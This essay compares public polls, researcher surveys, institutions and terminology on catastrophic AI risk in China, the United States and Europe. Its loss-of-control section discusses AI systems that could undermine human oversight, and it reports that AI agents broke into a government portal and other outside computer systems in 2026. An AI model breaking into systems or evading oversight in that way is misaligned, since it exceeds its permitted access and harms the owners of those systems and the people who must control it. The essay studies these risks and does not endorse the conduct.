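# How China, the United States and Europe perceive, fund and discuss catastrophic risk from advanced technologies

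## Catastrophic risk and the three research communities compared

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or severely harms very large numbers of people across countries. Since the early 2000s philosophers, scientists and, more recently, officials have studied such risks from technologies still in development, above all artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology. Much of the work on AI concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies in China, the United States and Europe (the European Union and the United Kingdom) build such models, but people in these places often describe the dangers in different words and study them in different kinds of institution.

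An existential risk is the most extreme kind of catastrophic risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 for an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", wording that the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* repeats. *Global catastrophic risks*, by the pseudonymous BrownHairedEevee, gives a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people as an example of a catastrophe that is not existential. The survivors could rebuild, which would be impossible if AI systems escaped human control and everyone died as a result.

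Neither "global catastrophe" nor "existential catastrophe" has a precise definition. Published definitions of a global catastrophe set the minimum anywhere from about 10 million to about 750 million deaths. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to and asks, among other things, whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value. The Alignment Forum entry also counts permanent global totalitarianism as existential. That definition depends on a judgement about which futures are worth having, and a Chinese official and a European philosopher may well disagree about that.

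### Routes to catastrophe

One route is misuse. The fear is that an AI model will supply the expertise a would-be attacker lacks to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or hazards. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. Even with a model's advice, a novice would still have to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Early trials comparing people using a model with people using only the internet found little or no effect, but a later one found that the model helped substantially on harmless stand-in tasks. Laws and treaty obligations make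 it hard to test how much models help with actual weapons.

Misuse for cyber attacks has a longer record. Bengio and colleagues, citing AI companies' own security analyses, report that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations. The catastrophic version would be an attack on critical infrastructure. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, an article in Brazil's Veja, lists such an attack and biological weapons among the worries that Washington and Beijing share.

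Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would require a system that is able to undermine oversight, is inclined to do so, and is deployed with enough access and permissions to do damage. Experts disagree about all three conditions. Some think loss of control could plausibly lead to human extinction, while others think that systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet operate autonomously for as long as the scenario requires. By November, Veja was reporting that OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government portal and several US government sites. The break-ins do not amount to loss of control as long as the operators can stop the agents, but they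 make the scenario less hypothetical than it seemed in February.

Engineered organisms are a separate risk, because someone can alter a pathogen without a chatbot and a laboratory can release one by accident. AI can also help design organisms. Researchers have used a model trained on biological data to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria, not people. Another group surveyed 375 biological AI tools and found that only 3% had any safeguards.

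The last route is an accidental conflict between rival states. Armed forces adopt AI to decide faster than an opponent, commanders under pressure come to rely on its recommendations, and an error starts or widens a fight that neither government wanted. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supported the principle but told VOA that concrete scenarios of how an AI error could trigger a war are still lacking. For now, the case for this route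 rests mostly on reasoning about how commanders would behave.

### Why a national comparison is hard

English has separate words for safety and security, while the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that people speak of safety when a thing may be faulty, as with aircraft, and of security when they fear an attacker. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026), who works on cyber science at Wuhan University, distinguishes the two by direction: safety is about the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security is about the harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. Zhao points to the British government's decision in February 2025 to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name signalled a shift of mission in English, but both words are usually translated into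 Chinese as *anquan*.

Zhao also shows how using *anquan* for both safety and security can weaken an engineering review. Suppose a developer claims that a self-driving car has a countermeasure for every hazard identified. An attacker who gets past the signature check on a software update could undermine that claim by altering how the car perceives the road. If the review documents call both hazards and attacks *anquan* problems, the reviewers may check only whether the list of hazards was complete and not ask for an analysis of possible attackers. Zhao wants Chinese scientists to write *anbao* (安保) for security and keep *anquan* for safety.

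The title of one Chinese standards document has been translated with both "security" and "safety". In February 2024 TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, issued 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求, giving it the English title "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published its translation as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), with a note that the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems, and much less deliberate abuse or sabotage.

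*Anquan* can be translated as "safety" or "security", but neither word conveys everything the rules for AI providers cover. Providers may not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy information", a category from China's rules on online content. They must get consent before using personal data, and they must exercise caution toward AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. An English reader would class these provisions as censorship, data security and loss of control, but in Chinese all of them are *anquan*. The provisions are not equally strict. The censorship rule sets a numerical threshold, while the clause on deception and self-copying requires only attention and caution.

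Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, draws a harder conclusion from a related standard released in 2025. The standard lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. He argues that Western analysts who see Chinese and foreign thinking converge on catastrophic risk have underestimated the priority given to political control. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) likewise traces the standards to the leadership's concern about content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. Colville is persuasive about these standards, but Chinese institutions also publish other work on the subject. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding discusses a 2025 report,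 by authors with ties to state bodies, that covers failures of "value alignment" along with jailbreaks and low-quality online content. Ding translates *anquan* as "safety/security" and leaves the reader to work out which is meant.

The same problem arises in diplomacy. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in English that Xi told Trump in November 2026 that the two countries should prevent "security risks associated with AI", a line reproduced in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Euronews' headline about the same summit, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), uses "safety" instead. Xi also asked that AI remain under human control, but what Chinese officials mean by that is disputed.

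The Center for AI Policy remarks that few languages distinguish "safety" from "security" as English does. The German *Sicherheit* covers both, much as *anquan* does. English also has a new ambiguity, because the Trump administration calls AI in general "superintelligence", a word that researchers normally reserve for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. VOA's article on the summit uses the word in both senses.

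Treating Europe as one community raises other problems. The EU has a binding AI Act and an AI Office to which companies report serious incidents, while the UK has left the EU and built a government institute that tests models. Switzerland has several strong laboratories but belongs to neither system. The meaning of "systemic risk" also varies. Under the AI Act it is a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, whereas Bengio and colleagues use it for changes that AI brings about in society, such as the loss of jobs.

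Researchers also move between countries. Bengio and colleagues list Andrew Yao under Tsinghua University in Beijing and Stuart Russell under the University of California, Berkeley. Yao took his doctorates in the United States and taught there for decades before he moved to Tsinghua, and Russell studied at Oxford before he went to California. A count by employer would put Yao in China and Russell in the United States, but a count by place of first degree or doctorate would sort them differently. Companies can also be hard to assign to one country. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and an American owner.

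### Who does the work

In China, universities, state research institutes and companies do most of the work, and standards committees bring them together. The TC260 document lists drafters from Tsinghua and Fudan universities, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and firms such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists a similar mix of contributors, along with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and one researcher from Cambridge. Most people on such lists probably work on content, data or network protection, so the lists overstate the number who study catastrophic risk. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, leading institutions also formed CnAISDA, a network they presented in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. The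 newsletter's publisher, Concordia AI, is one of the few specialist groups outside the state and the universities.

American research relies more on private organizations. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI study the risks of their own models. They have access that outsiders lack, but they also have a stake in the results. Researchers at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also contribute, as do think tanks and non-profits such as RAND, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI development.

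European research has two main centres, Britain and the EU. In Britain, government staff at the AI Security Institute test advanced models, and other researchers work at the universities of Oxford and Cambridge and at small specialist organisations such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Apollo Research. In the EU, researchers more often work in public institutes, such as Inria in France and the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, though there are a few newer policy groups such as SaferAI and the KIRA Center. Most of these American and European names come from the contributor lists of Bengio and colleagues. A chair in Montreal and a secretariat split between Montreal and London drew up those lists, which may therefore favour people already in their circle.

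### Worry, estimates, words and commitments

Accounts of how seriously a country takes catastrophic risk often conflate four things: how worried its public is, what probabilities its researchers give, what its officials say, and how much money or staff anyone has committed. A country can be high on one and low on another. At the November 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and opposed "globalist regulation" while his government was setting up a channel with Beijing for serious AI incidents. Americans make up much of the International AI Safety Report's contributor list, but its list of governments that nominated advisers includes China and not the United States.

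Opinion polls measure how people perceive risk. They can show what share of people say they are worried when asked, and how that share changes over time if the wording stays the same. They provide little evidence of what people would give up to reduce the risk, and a question that uses the Chinese word *anquan* may not mean the same as its English original.

Surveys of researchers produce probabilities, but they are mainly useful for showing how much opinions differ and why. Nobody can check an estimate of the probability of human extinction against past cases, and researchers who respond may differ from those who don't.

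Public statements record what a scientist, company or official was willing to say on a given date. They are weak evidence of private belief, since speakers have audiences to please, and even weaker evidence of what will happen next.

Funding records are the closest measure of commitment, provided that pledges are separated from spending. Bengio and colleagues report that the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, but it is unclear how much will go to resilience. The British institute's grants for the same purpose total at most £4 million, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. Institutional histories show who founded a body, under whose authority and with how many staff, but surviving organisations tend to write them.

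Research papers and published safety tests show what people worked on. But a count of papers depends on the search terms used, and companies and armed forces leave some results unpublished. Cases from biology show how scientists and governments acted when a danger was concrete enough to force a decision. But there are few such cases, and pathogens differ from software in ways that limit the analogy.

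### Three tracks of dialogue

Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments. The US–China dialogue on "superintelligence" is an example. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent describes plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Track 2 talks involve only private experts, who cannot make binding commitments and so are freer to discuss a subject before their governments have a position on it. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts. The officials usually attend in a personal capacity so that they can listen and test ideas without committing their ministries.

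The labels assume that one can tell officials from private experts, which is often difficult in China. The 2025 report that Ding discusses has four authors, whose affiliations include the ministries responsible for industry and for public security. If one of them came to a workshop as a technical specialist, a Western host might record the meeting as Track 2, even though the guest would report back to their employer. Records of talks can show who met and what statements they agreed to publish, but they rarely show what was said in private and cannot show whether anyone would answer the phone in a crisis.

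## Opinion polls of the public

In cross-national polls about AI, respondents in China are regularly among the most hopeful and Americans among the most worried. Most of these polls ask about products, jobs and daily life. Someone can expect AI to improve all of these and still think it might one day kill a great many people, so general optimism is weak evidence about whether people believe AI could cause a catastrophe.

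### Hopes and worries about AI in general

The polling company Ipsos has run its AI Monitor survey every year since 2022. Between 21 March and 4 April 2025 it questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compendium from Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI). Some 59% agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", up from 55% in 2024. In 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents had agreed, the highest share in the survey, compared with 35% of Americans (cited in Corvino and Li, 2024, *Survey*). By 2025 the Chinese share had risen by nine points, which would put it near 87%. The share also rose by 12 points in Germany, ten in France and five in Great Britain, though all three stayed below parts of Asia. Ipsos gave Stanford HAI its 2025 figures for China but may not have published them itself,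 so they are harder to check than the rest.

In its next edition, Ipsos (2026) compared countries around the Pacific. The share of people who expected wider use of AI to improve the economy was highest in China (77%), followed by India (65%). In Australia and New Zealand, more people expected wider use of AI to harm the economy than to improve it.

Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness about AI in separate questions, so one person can report both. In 2025, respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half of them were nervous. The average for nervousness across all countries surveyed was 52%, so China's figure may be only slightly below average.

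The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, instead asks people to choose whether they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited, according to Pew's *ICYMI* (2026). Supporters of the two main parties gave almost identical answers. The 5,023 respondents came from a panel that Pew recruits by choosing home addresses at random, according to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. People who seldom go online are therefore more likely to be selected than they would be for an ordinary internet survey.

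Pew Research Center also polled 25 countries in spring 2025 and reported that 34% of people in the median country were more concerned than excited about AI. Only Italy matched the American level, and South Korea had the lowest share, at 16%, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that a median of 27% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 53% for the EU.

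Answers about trust depend a good deal on how the question is worded and who is asked. Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "effectively". In the same year, Ipsos asked about regulating it "responsibly" and got 31%, the lowest share in any country on its chart. Small differences between countries mean little when two polls of one country differ by 13 points, but the gap of more than 40 points between Chinese and Americans on the benefits of AI is too large to dismiss. Within Europe, Ipsos found that 61% of Poles trusted their government on AI, compared with 39% of people in Great Britain and 33% in Hungary.

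The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran the largest of these surveys, questioning 48,340 people online in 47 countries. More than 80% of employees in China said they regularly used AI at work, and about as many trusted it. In most North American and European countries, about half used it regularly, and between 40% and 48% trusted it. Trust here meant a willingness to base decisions on an AI tool's output and to share information with it, so these figures are weak evidence of whether people think advanced AI might escape human control.

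### The survey at Tsinghua and Peking universities

Corvino and Li's survey comes closer to the subject of catastrophe. In April 2024 they surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China. They recruited the students through each university's Treehole (树洞), an online platform open only to current students, and paid each between 3 and 20 yuan. About 60% of the respondents were men, which they think is close to the true proportion at the two universities. They acknowledge that students at such selective universities do not represent the Chinese population as a whole.

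Four in five agreed that "AI will do more good than harm for society", and 7.5% disagreed. Agreement was higher among men (83%) than women (76%). More respondents opposed (43%) than supported (35%) a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, whereas American polls in 2023 found between 51% and 61% in favour. The Center for Long-Term AI, a research group in Beijing, found that 27% of its Chinese respondents supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, but 91% of respondents wanted compulsory rules on ethics, safety and governance for large models used in social services.

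The students were also both optimistic about AI and in favour of rules, with 85% wanting the Chinese government to regulate it. Opposition in China to a pause therefore does not imply opposition to regulation. In American polls from 2022 and 2023, support for regulation ranged from 55% for an agency modelled on the drug regulator to 82% for regulation in general.

Most of the students (60.7%) disagreed with the statement that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 26% agreed. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements they read, so majority disagreement is fairly good evidence of a real opinion. However, the students may have disagreed either because they think safety requires cooperation or because they think AI will not be safe with or without it. American opinion on cooperation was mixed. In two polls in late 2023 by the Artificial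 Intelligence Policy Institute, 59% backed an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare, but 71% disapproved of the chip designer Nvidia selling China high-performance chips.

Corvino and Li then asked the students to rank possible causes of human extinction by likelihood. Misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with what people want, came last, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. It received the fewest first-place rankings and the lowest combined score. American adults also ranked AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question in 2023, so this result does not show a difference between the two countries.

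Existential risk placed much higher in another ranking, which covered worries about AI itself. Surveillance or loss of privacy came top, with 27% of first choices. Existential risk came second on first choices and third, behind misinformation, on the combined total. It ranked above wealth inequality, political tension and bias.

The same student can give both answers without contradiction. The first ranking compares AI with nuclear weapons and other possible causes of extinction, while the second compares extinction with other harms that AI might do. A student who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a thousand might rank it below every other cause of extinction and still worry about it more than about biased software, because extinction would be so much worse. Neither ranking measures how worried students are. Someone who gives nuclear war a 40% chance of ending humanity and AI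 a 30% chance may rank AI last, as may someone who thinks both chances are negligible.

In the survey, existential risk got more first choices than misinformation but fewer points. To see how this can happen, suppose that ten students rank three worries, giving three points to the first, two to the second and one to the third. If four put existential risk first and six put it last, it gets 18 points. If three put misinformation first and seven put it second, it gets 23. One likely reading of the survey result is that a minority of students cared a great deal about existential risk and many others hardly at all.

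The term "misaligned" may also have lowered AI's position in the first ranking. Students who feared that a terrorist would use a chatbot to make a virus had to vote for pandemics, and those who feared that a military AI system would set off a nuclear exchange had to vote for nuclear war.

The question of whether AI could eventually threaten the human race is more useful for gauging the students' level of concern. Only 17% agreed that it could, 64% disagreed and the rest were neutral or unsure. Even this result is a little hard to interpret, because the printed question asks how worried the student is, while the reported answers show whether students agreed that such a threat is possible.

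Corvino and Li also asked the Chinese students about everyday worry, using the exact wording of a Rethink Priorities question. Rethink Priorities had found that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about the effects of AI on their lives. Among the Chinese students the figure was 49%, while 31% were worried. Even if everyone who gave a neutral or uncertain answer were counted as unworried, the Chinese figure would be 69%. Corvino and Li describe the tendency as similar in both countries, but the Chinese students worried more than the Americans.

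### Polls about extinction and loss of control

Several American polls have included direct questions about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares some that use the wording of a 2023 statement in which AI researchers and executives said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside such risks as pandemics and nuclear war. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) describes a poll by The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-backed Chinese news outlet, on loss of control over AI.

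| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | 1,000 US adults | How likely AI is to cause human extinction | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | The 2023 statement | 70% agreed |
| Harvard Undergraduate Association, 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | The 2023 statement | About 40% agreed |
| The Paper, March 2024 | Chinese respondents, more than two-thirds under 35 | Whether AI's continued development might lead to loss of control | 63% agreed |
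| Corvino and Li, April 2024 | 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities | Whether AI could threaten the human race | 17% agreed |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | 89 people at a Harvard talk, before it began | The 2023 statement | 93% agreed |

More Americans agreed with the 2023 statement than called extinction likely, probably because even an unlikely disaster may be worth preventing. Rethink Priorities asked about extinction within 10 or 50 years and got lower estimates of its likelihood than YouGov, so the time limit also affects people's answers.

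The Harvard undergraduates were 30 percentage points less likely than American voters to agree with the same sentence. This affects how to interpret the Chinese survey, because Corvino and Li mostly compare elite students with American adults of all kinds. Some of the difference they found may be between elite students and the general public rather than between countries. Asking students at Tsinghua and Harvard the same question in the same month would be a fairer test.

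The 93% figure comes from people who had chosen to attend a talk by Nate Soares based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares co-wrote both the book and the survey paper. The audience also estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from between 40% and 60% before the event to between 60% and 80% about an hour later. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. The survey suggests that newcomers' estimates can change easily, at least in the short term, but it does not show what Americans in general think. Nearly all the polling described here took place before AI agents broke into outside computer systems in the summer of 2026, so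 it cannot show whether those incidents changed opinion.

The two Chinese polls in the table took place within weeks of each other but support different conclusions. Loss of control is a broader idea than a threat to the human race, and Zhou, Ng and Tse note that it is unclear what The Paper meant by it. The Paper's poll also did not ask how respondents would weigh the dangers against the benefits. Zhou, Ng and Tse conclude from the Chinese polling up to May 2024 that the public seemed to think advanced AI could cause extinction but also that people could control the risk. They qualify both conclusions because no poll had a fully representative sample and those on advanced AI were not at all representative. The polls therefore do not establish whether most Chinese people believe an AI catastrophe is possible.

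*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) directly compared 52 people in Germany with 60 in China, all recruited through the researchers' own contacts. Each participant rated 15 out of 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade. On a scale from −100 to +100, the Germans rated the likelihood that AI will destroy humanity at −54 on average, one of their lowest scores. But only about a dozen people in each country rated any given statement, and some results are odd. For example, the Germans rated AI increasing social justice as one of the greatest risks. The averages across all the statements are more reliable. The Chinese participants rated the risks at 3.5 and the benefits at 21.5, while the Germans rated the risks at 18.4 and the benefits at 7.1. When asked how positive or negative they found each prospect, the Chinese averaged about +20 and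 the Germans about −12.

### Whether people in China worry less

The evidence that people in China hope for more from AI is stronger than the evidence that they fear it less. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sindermann and others in which Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than Germans but did not differ from them in fear. In Brauner and colleagues' own study, the Germans scored slightly higher on a standard scale of negative attitudes to AI, but the difference was not significant. When judging whether a prospect was good or bad, the Chinese participants gave risk and benefit about equal weight, while the Germans gave benefit much more weight than risk. Chinese respondents therefore do not seem to simply ignore risks. The students' answers on everyday worry fit the same pattern, but those on threats to humanity do not.

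Some of the optimism may come from who answers the polls. Stanford HAI warns that online surveys in emerging economies reach too many young, urban and educated people. Such people tend to like AI. In a survey of 20 countries cited by Brauner and colleagues, people who were young, male or well educated had a better opinion of AI, and traits of this kind explained more than national culture did. However, the Melbourne researchers report that their differences between countries remain after they adjust for age and education. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the adjustment doesn't account for whether respondents live in cities, and no statistical correction can recover the views of people the survey never reached. Polling in villages, or sampling by address as Pew does for its American panel, would show how much the polling method affects the results.

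Political caution may plausibly explain some answers. Corvino and Li promised anonymity, but the students had to give a WeChat ID to be paid, and the large majorities for regulation and for cooperation with Washington both match official policy. It is also unclear how much the 85% support for regulation has to do with AI, because we don't know how many of the students would want the government to regulate any other industry. However, the same students named surveillance as their greatest worry about AI. A very guarded respondent might have avoided that answer, although it may have felt safe because the question did not mention the Chinese state. A list experiment, in which people say how many of several statements they agree with but not which ones, could measure the effect of caution. Until someone runs one on these questions, it is only a conjecture that caution explains optimism about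 AI in general.

Translation could distort answers in either direction. Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used the common Chinese phrase for "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能). This may sound milder, because to an English reader "transformative AI" means technology that remakes society. A question about whether AI will be developed safely is also ambiguous in Chinese, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The researchers tried to word each question so that a respondent would give the same answer in either language. Giving bilingual people one version or the other at random would test whether they succeeded and measure any effect of the translation.

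Many observers connect Chinese optimism with fast economic growth, since people who have seen new technology arrive along with higher incomes may expect the same of AI. This is a reasonable conjecture, and international comparisons partly support it. In an eight-country survey from 2021 that Brauner and colleagues cite, excitement dominated in India, Brazil and Nigeria, while worry dominated in the United States, Canada and Australia. Corvino and Li find that their students resemble respondents in developing countries more than those in the West. But people in Singapore, a rich country, are also very optimistic, and in India the share who are nervous about AI rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025. Because developing countries also differ from rich ones in age structure and in how much people use AI at work, a better test would compare Chinese people who grew up before and after the boom,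 or in provinces that grew at different speeds.

Trust in the state is a somewhat better supported explanation. In the Ipsos poll, the countries that trusted their governments most on AI were Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%), all of them optimistic about AI, and Americans had the least trust. But the chart omits China, the most important case for this explanation. Distrust also doesn't always come with anxiety. Only 32% of Japanese respondents trusted their government to regulate AI in 2025, yet Ipsos's 2026 edition found relatively low nervousness in Japan, along with low excitement. Earlier research cited by Brauner and colleagues found more support for state control of technology in China than in Germany. But support for control is a poor measure of trust, since people may want the government to regulate AI because they distrust the companies that make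 it.

News coverage may also affect opinion. A 2019 study of Chinese media users by Cui and Wu found that media use was related to how beneficial people thought AI was, but not to how risky they thought it was. Brauner and colleagues suggest that the reason may be that state-controlled media present AI favourably. That would help explain why Chinese and German respondents differ more in their hopes for AI than in their fears, but Cui and Wu found only a correlation, and people who already like AI may seek out more news about it.

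## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers

AI researchers understand the technology better than the public does, but they have no proven skill at predicting its effects on society. In the largest survey of them, those who took their first degree in Asia gave a higher median probability of human extinction from AI than those who took it in North America or Europe. Interviews from 2025 seem to contradict this, since some participants described researchers in China as doubtful about the more dramatic scenarios. But very little of the evidence comes from people who work in China.

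### How AI Impacts asks about extinction

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. For the October 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459, offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses (15%). They kept the invitations vague about the subject to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on it.

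Each respondent answered only some of the questions. AI Impacts wrote three versions of the question on extinction and assigned them at random. All three also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) adds the share of respondents who gave a high estimate on each of the three.

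| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet its median estimate is twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no respondent gave contradictory answers. But a disaster can seem more likely when the question describes how it would happen, and here a change of wording moved the median by as much as the difference between Asia and the West.

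Medians can also make a small difference look large when people answer in round numbers. The share who answered 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51% between the first version and the second, but this doubled the median, or middle answer. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities.

Other methods produce lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while people with a strong forecasting record put it at 0.38%. The tournament's organizers also found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked, and were much lower if the graduates first saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but their 5% figure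 is still not a measurement of the risk.

In the survey, 73% of researchers thought that AI helping dangerous groups to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 86% thought the same of false information, such as deepfakes. The share who wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI rose from 49% in 2016 to 70%.

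### Why the Asian median is higher

On the direct question about extinction, the median was 10% among people whose first degree was from Asia and 5% among those whose first degree was from North America or Europe. Yet the Asian group was also more hopeful. Another question asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run results for humanity. These are the median answers from Grace and colleagues, who give no separate figures for Europe:

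| Region of first degree | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |

The rows do not add up to 100%, because the median for each result may come from a different person.

A person can give a high probability to both extremes without contradiction. Someone who expects AI to change everything may think that it will either cure most diseases or kill everyone, and that outcomes in between are unlikely. In the survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad result. Among those who thought good results more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad result.

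However, the table shows that the Asian group was more optimistic than the North American group on this question, rather than giving more weight to both extremes. Its medians were higher for both kinds of good result and lower for "on balance bad". The median for an extremely bad result, for which the question gave human extinction as the example, was 5% in both regions. The Asian group gave a higher probability of disaster only when AI Impacts asked about extinction on its own.

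The difference in question format could explain this. People who have to divide 100% among five results may lower their figure for extinction to leave enough for the other four, which the direct question doesn't require. Across the whole survey, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad result a probability of at least 10%, compared with 41% to 51% on the direct questions. If the Asian group was already near the point where its median jumps from 5% to 10%, a shift of this size could have been enough to cause that jump. The regions may then differ by only a few percentage points in the share of people who are worried.

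There are other reasons not to rely heavily on the regional medians. The preprint gives no margin of error for them and does not explain how the three versions of the question were combined. Its appendix also contains at least one apparent mistake. In one table, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the subject put the probability of an extremely bad result above 10%, but the next table gives a median of 5% for the same group, when the first figure would require a median above 10%.

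A difference over timing is better established. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than everyone else. In all three surveys, from 2016, 2022 and 2023, they expected it significantly sooner than respondents who had studied in North America. The shorter timeline might help explain the higher extinction figure, since a danger may seem more real if the technology behind it is close. It could equally explain the greater hope for an extremely good result.

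### Studying in Asia and working in China

The Asian group is a poor substitute for researchers in China because it includes graduates of Indian, Japanese, Korean and Iranian universities, and many of its members have since moved abroad. A person's first degree may reflect early influences, but their present employer probably has more effect on which arguments they hear and what they can safely say.

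An earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), had enough respondents with first degrees from Chinese universities to report their average answers. But so few respondents did research in China that the team left this group out of its chart of trust in the American and Chinese armed forces.

A low response rate can distort a median even when the sample is large. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 would put the chance of extinction at 10% and 600 would put it at 5%. The true median is 5%. If 20% of the more worried group reply but only 12% of the others do, the replies are 80 answers of 10% and 72 answers of 5%. The median becomes 10%, with an overall response rate of about 15%, as in the AI Impacts survey.

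Grace and colleagues checked for nonresponse bias by comparing 369 people who responded with 589 who did not, using public information. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. This slightly reduces their influence on the overall results, but it would bias the Asian median only if respondents in Asia held different views from nonrespondents there, which public information about careers cannot show. Only 10% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, which is some evidence that the survey did not attract mainly people with a special interest in the subject.

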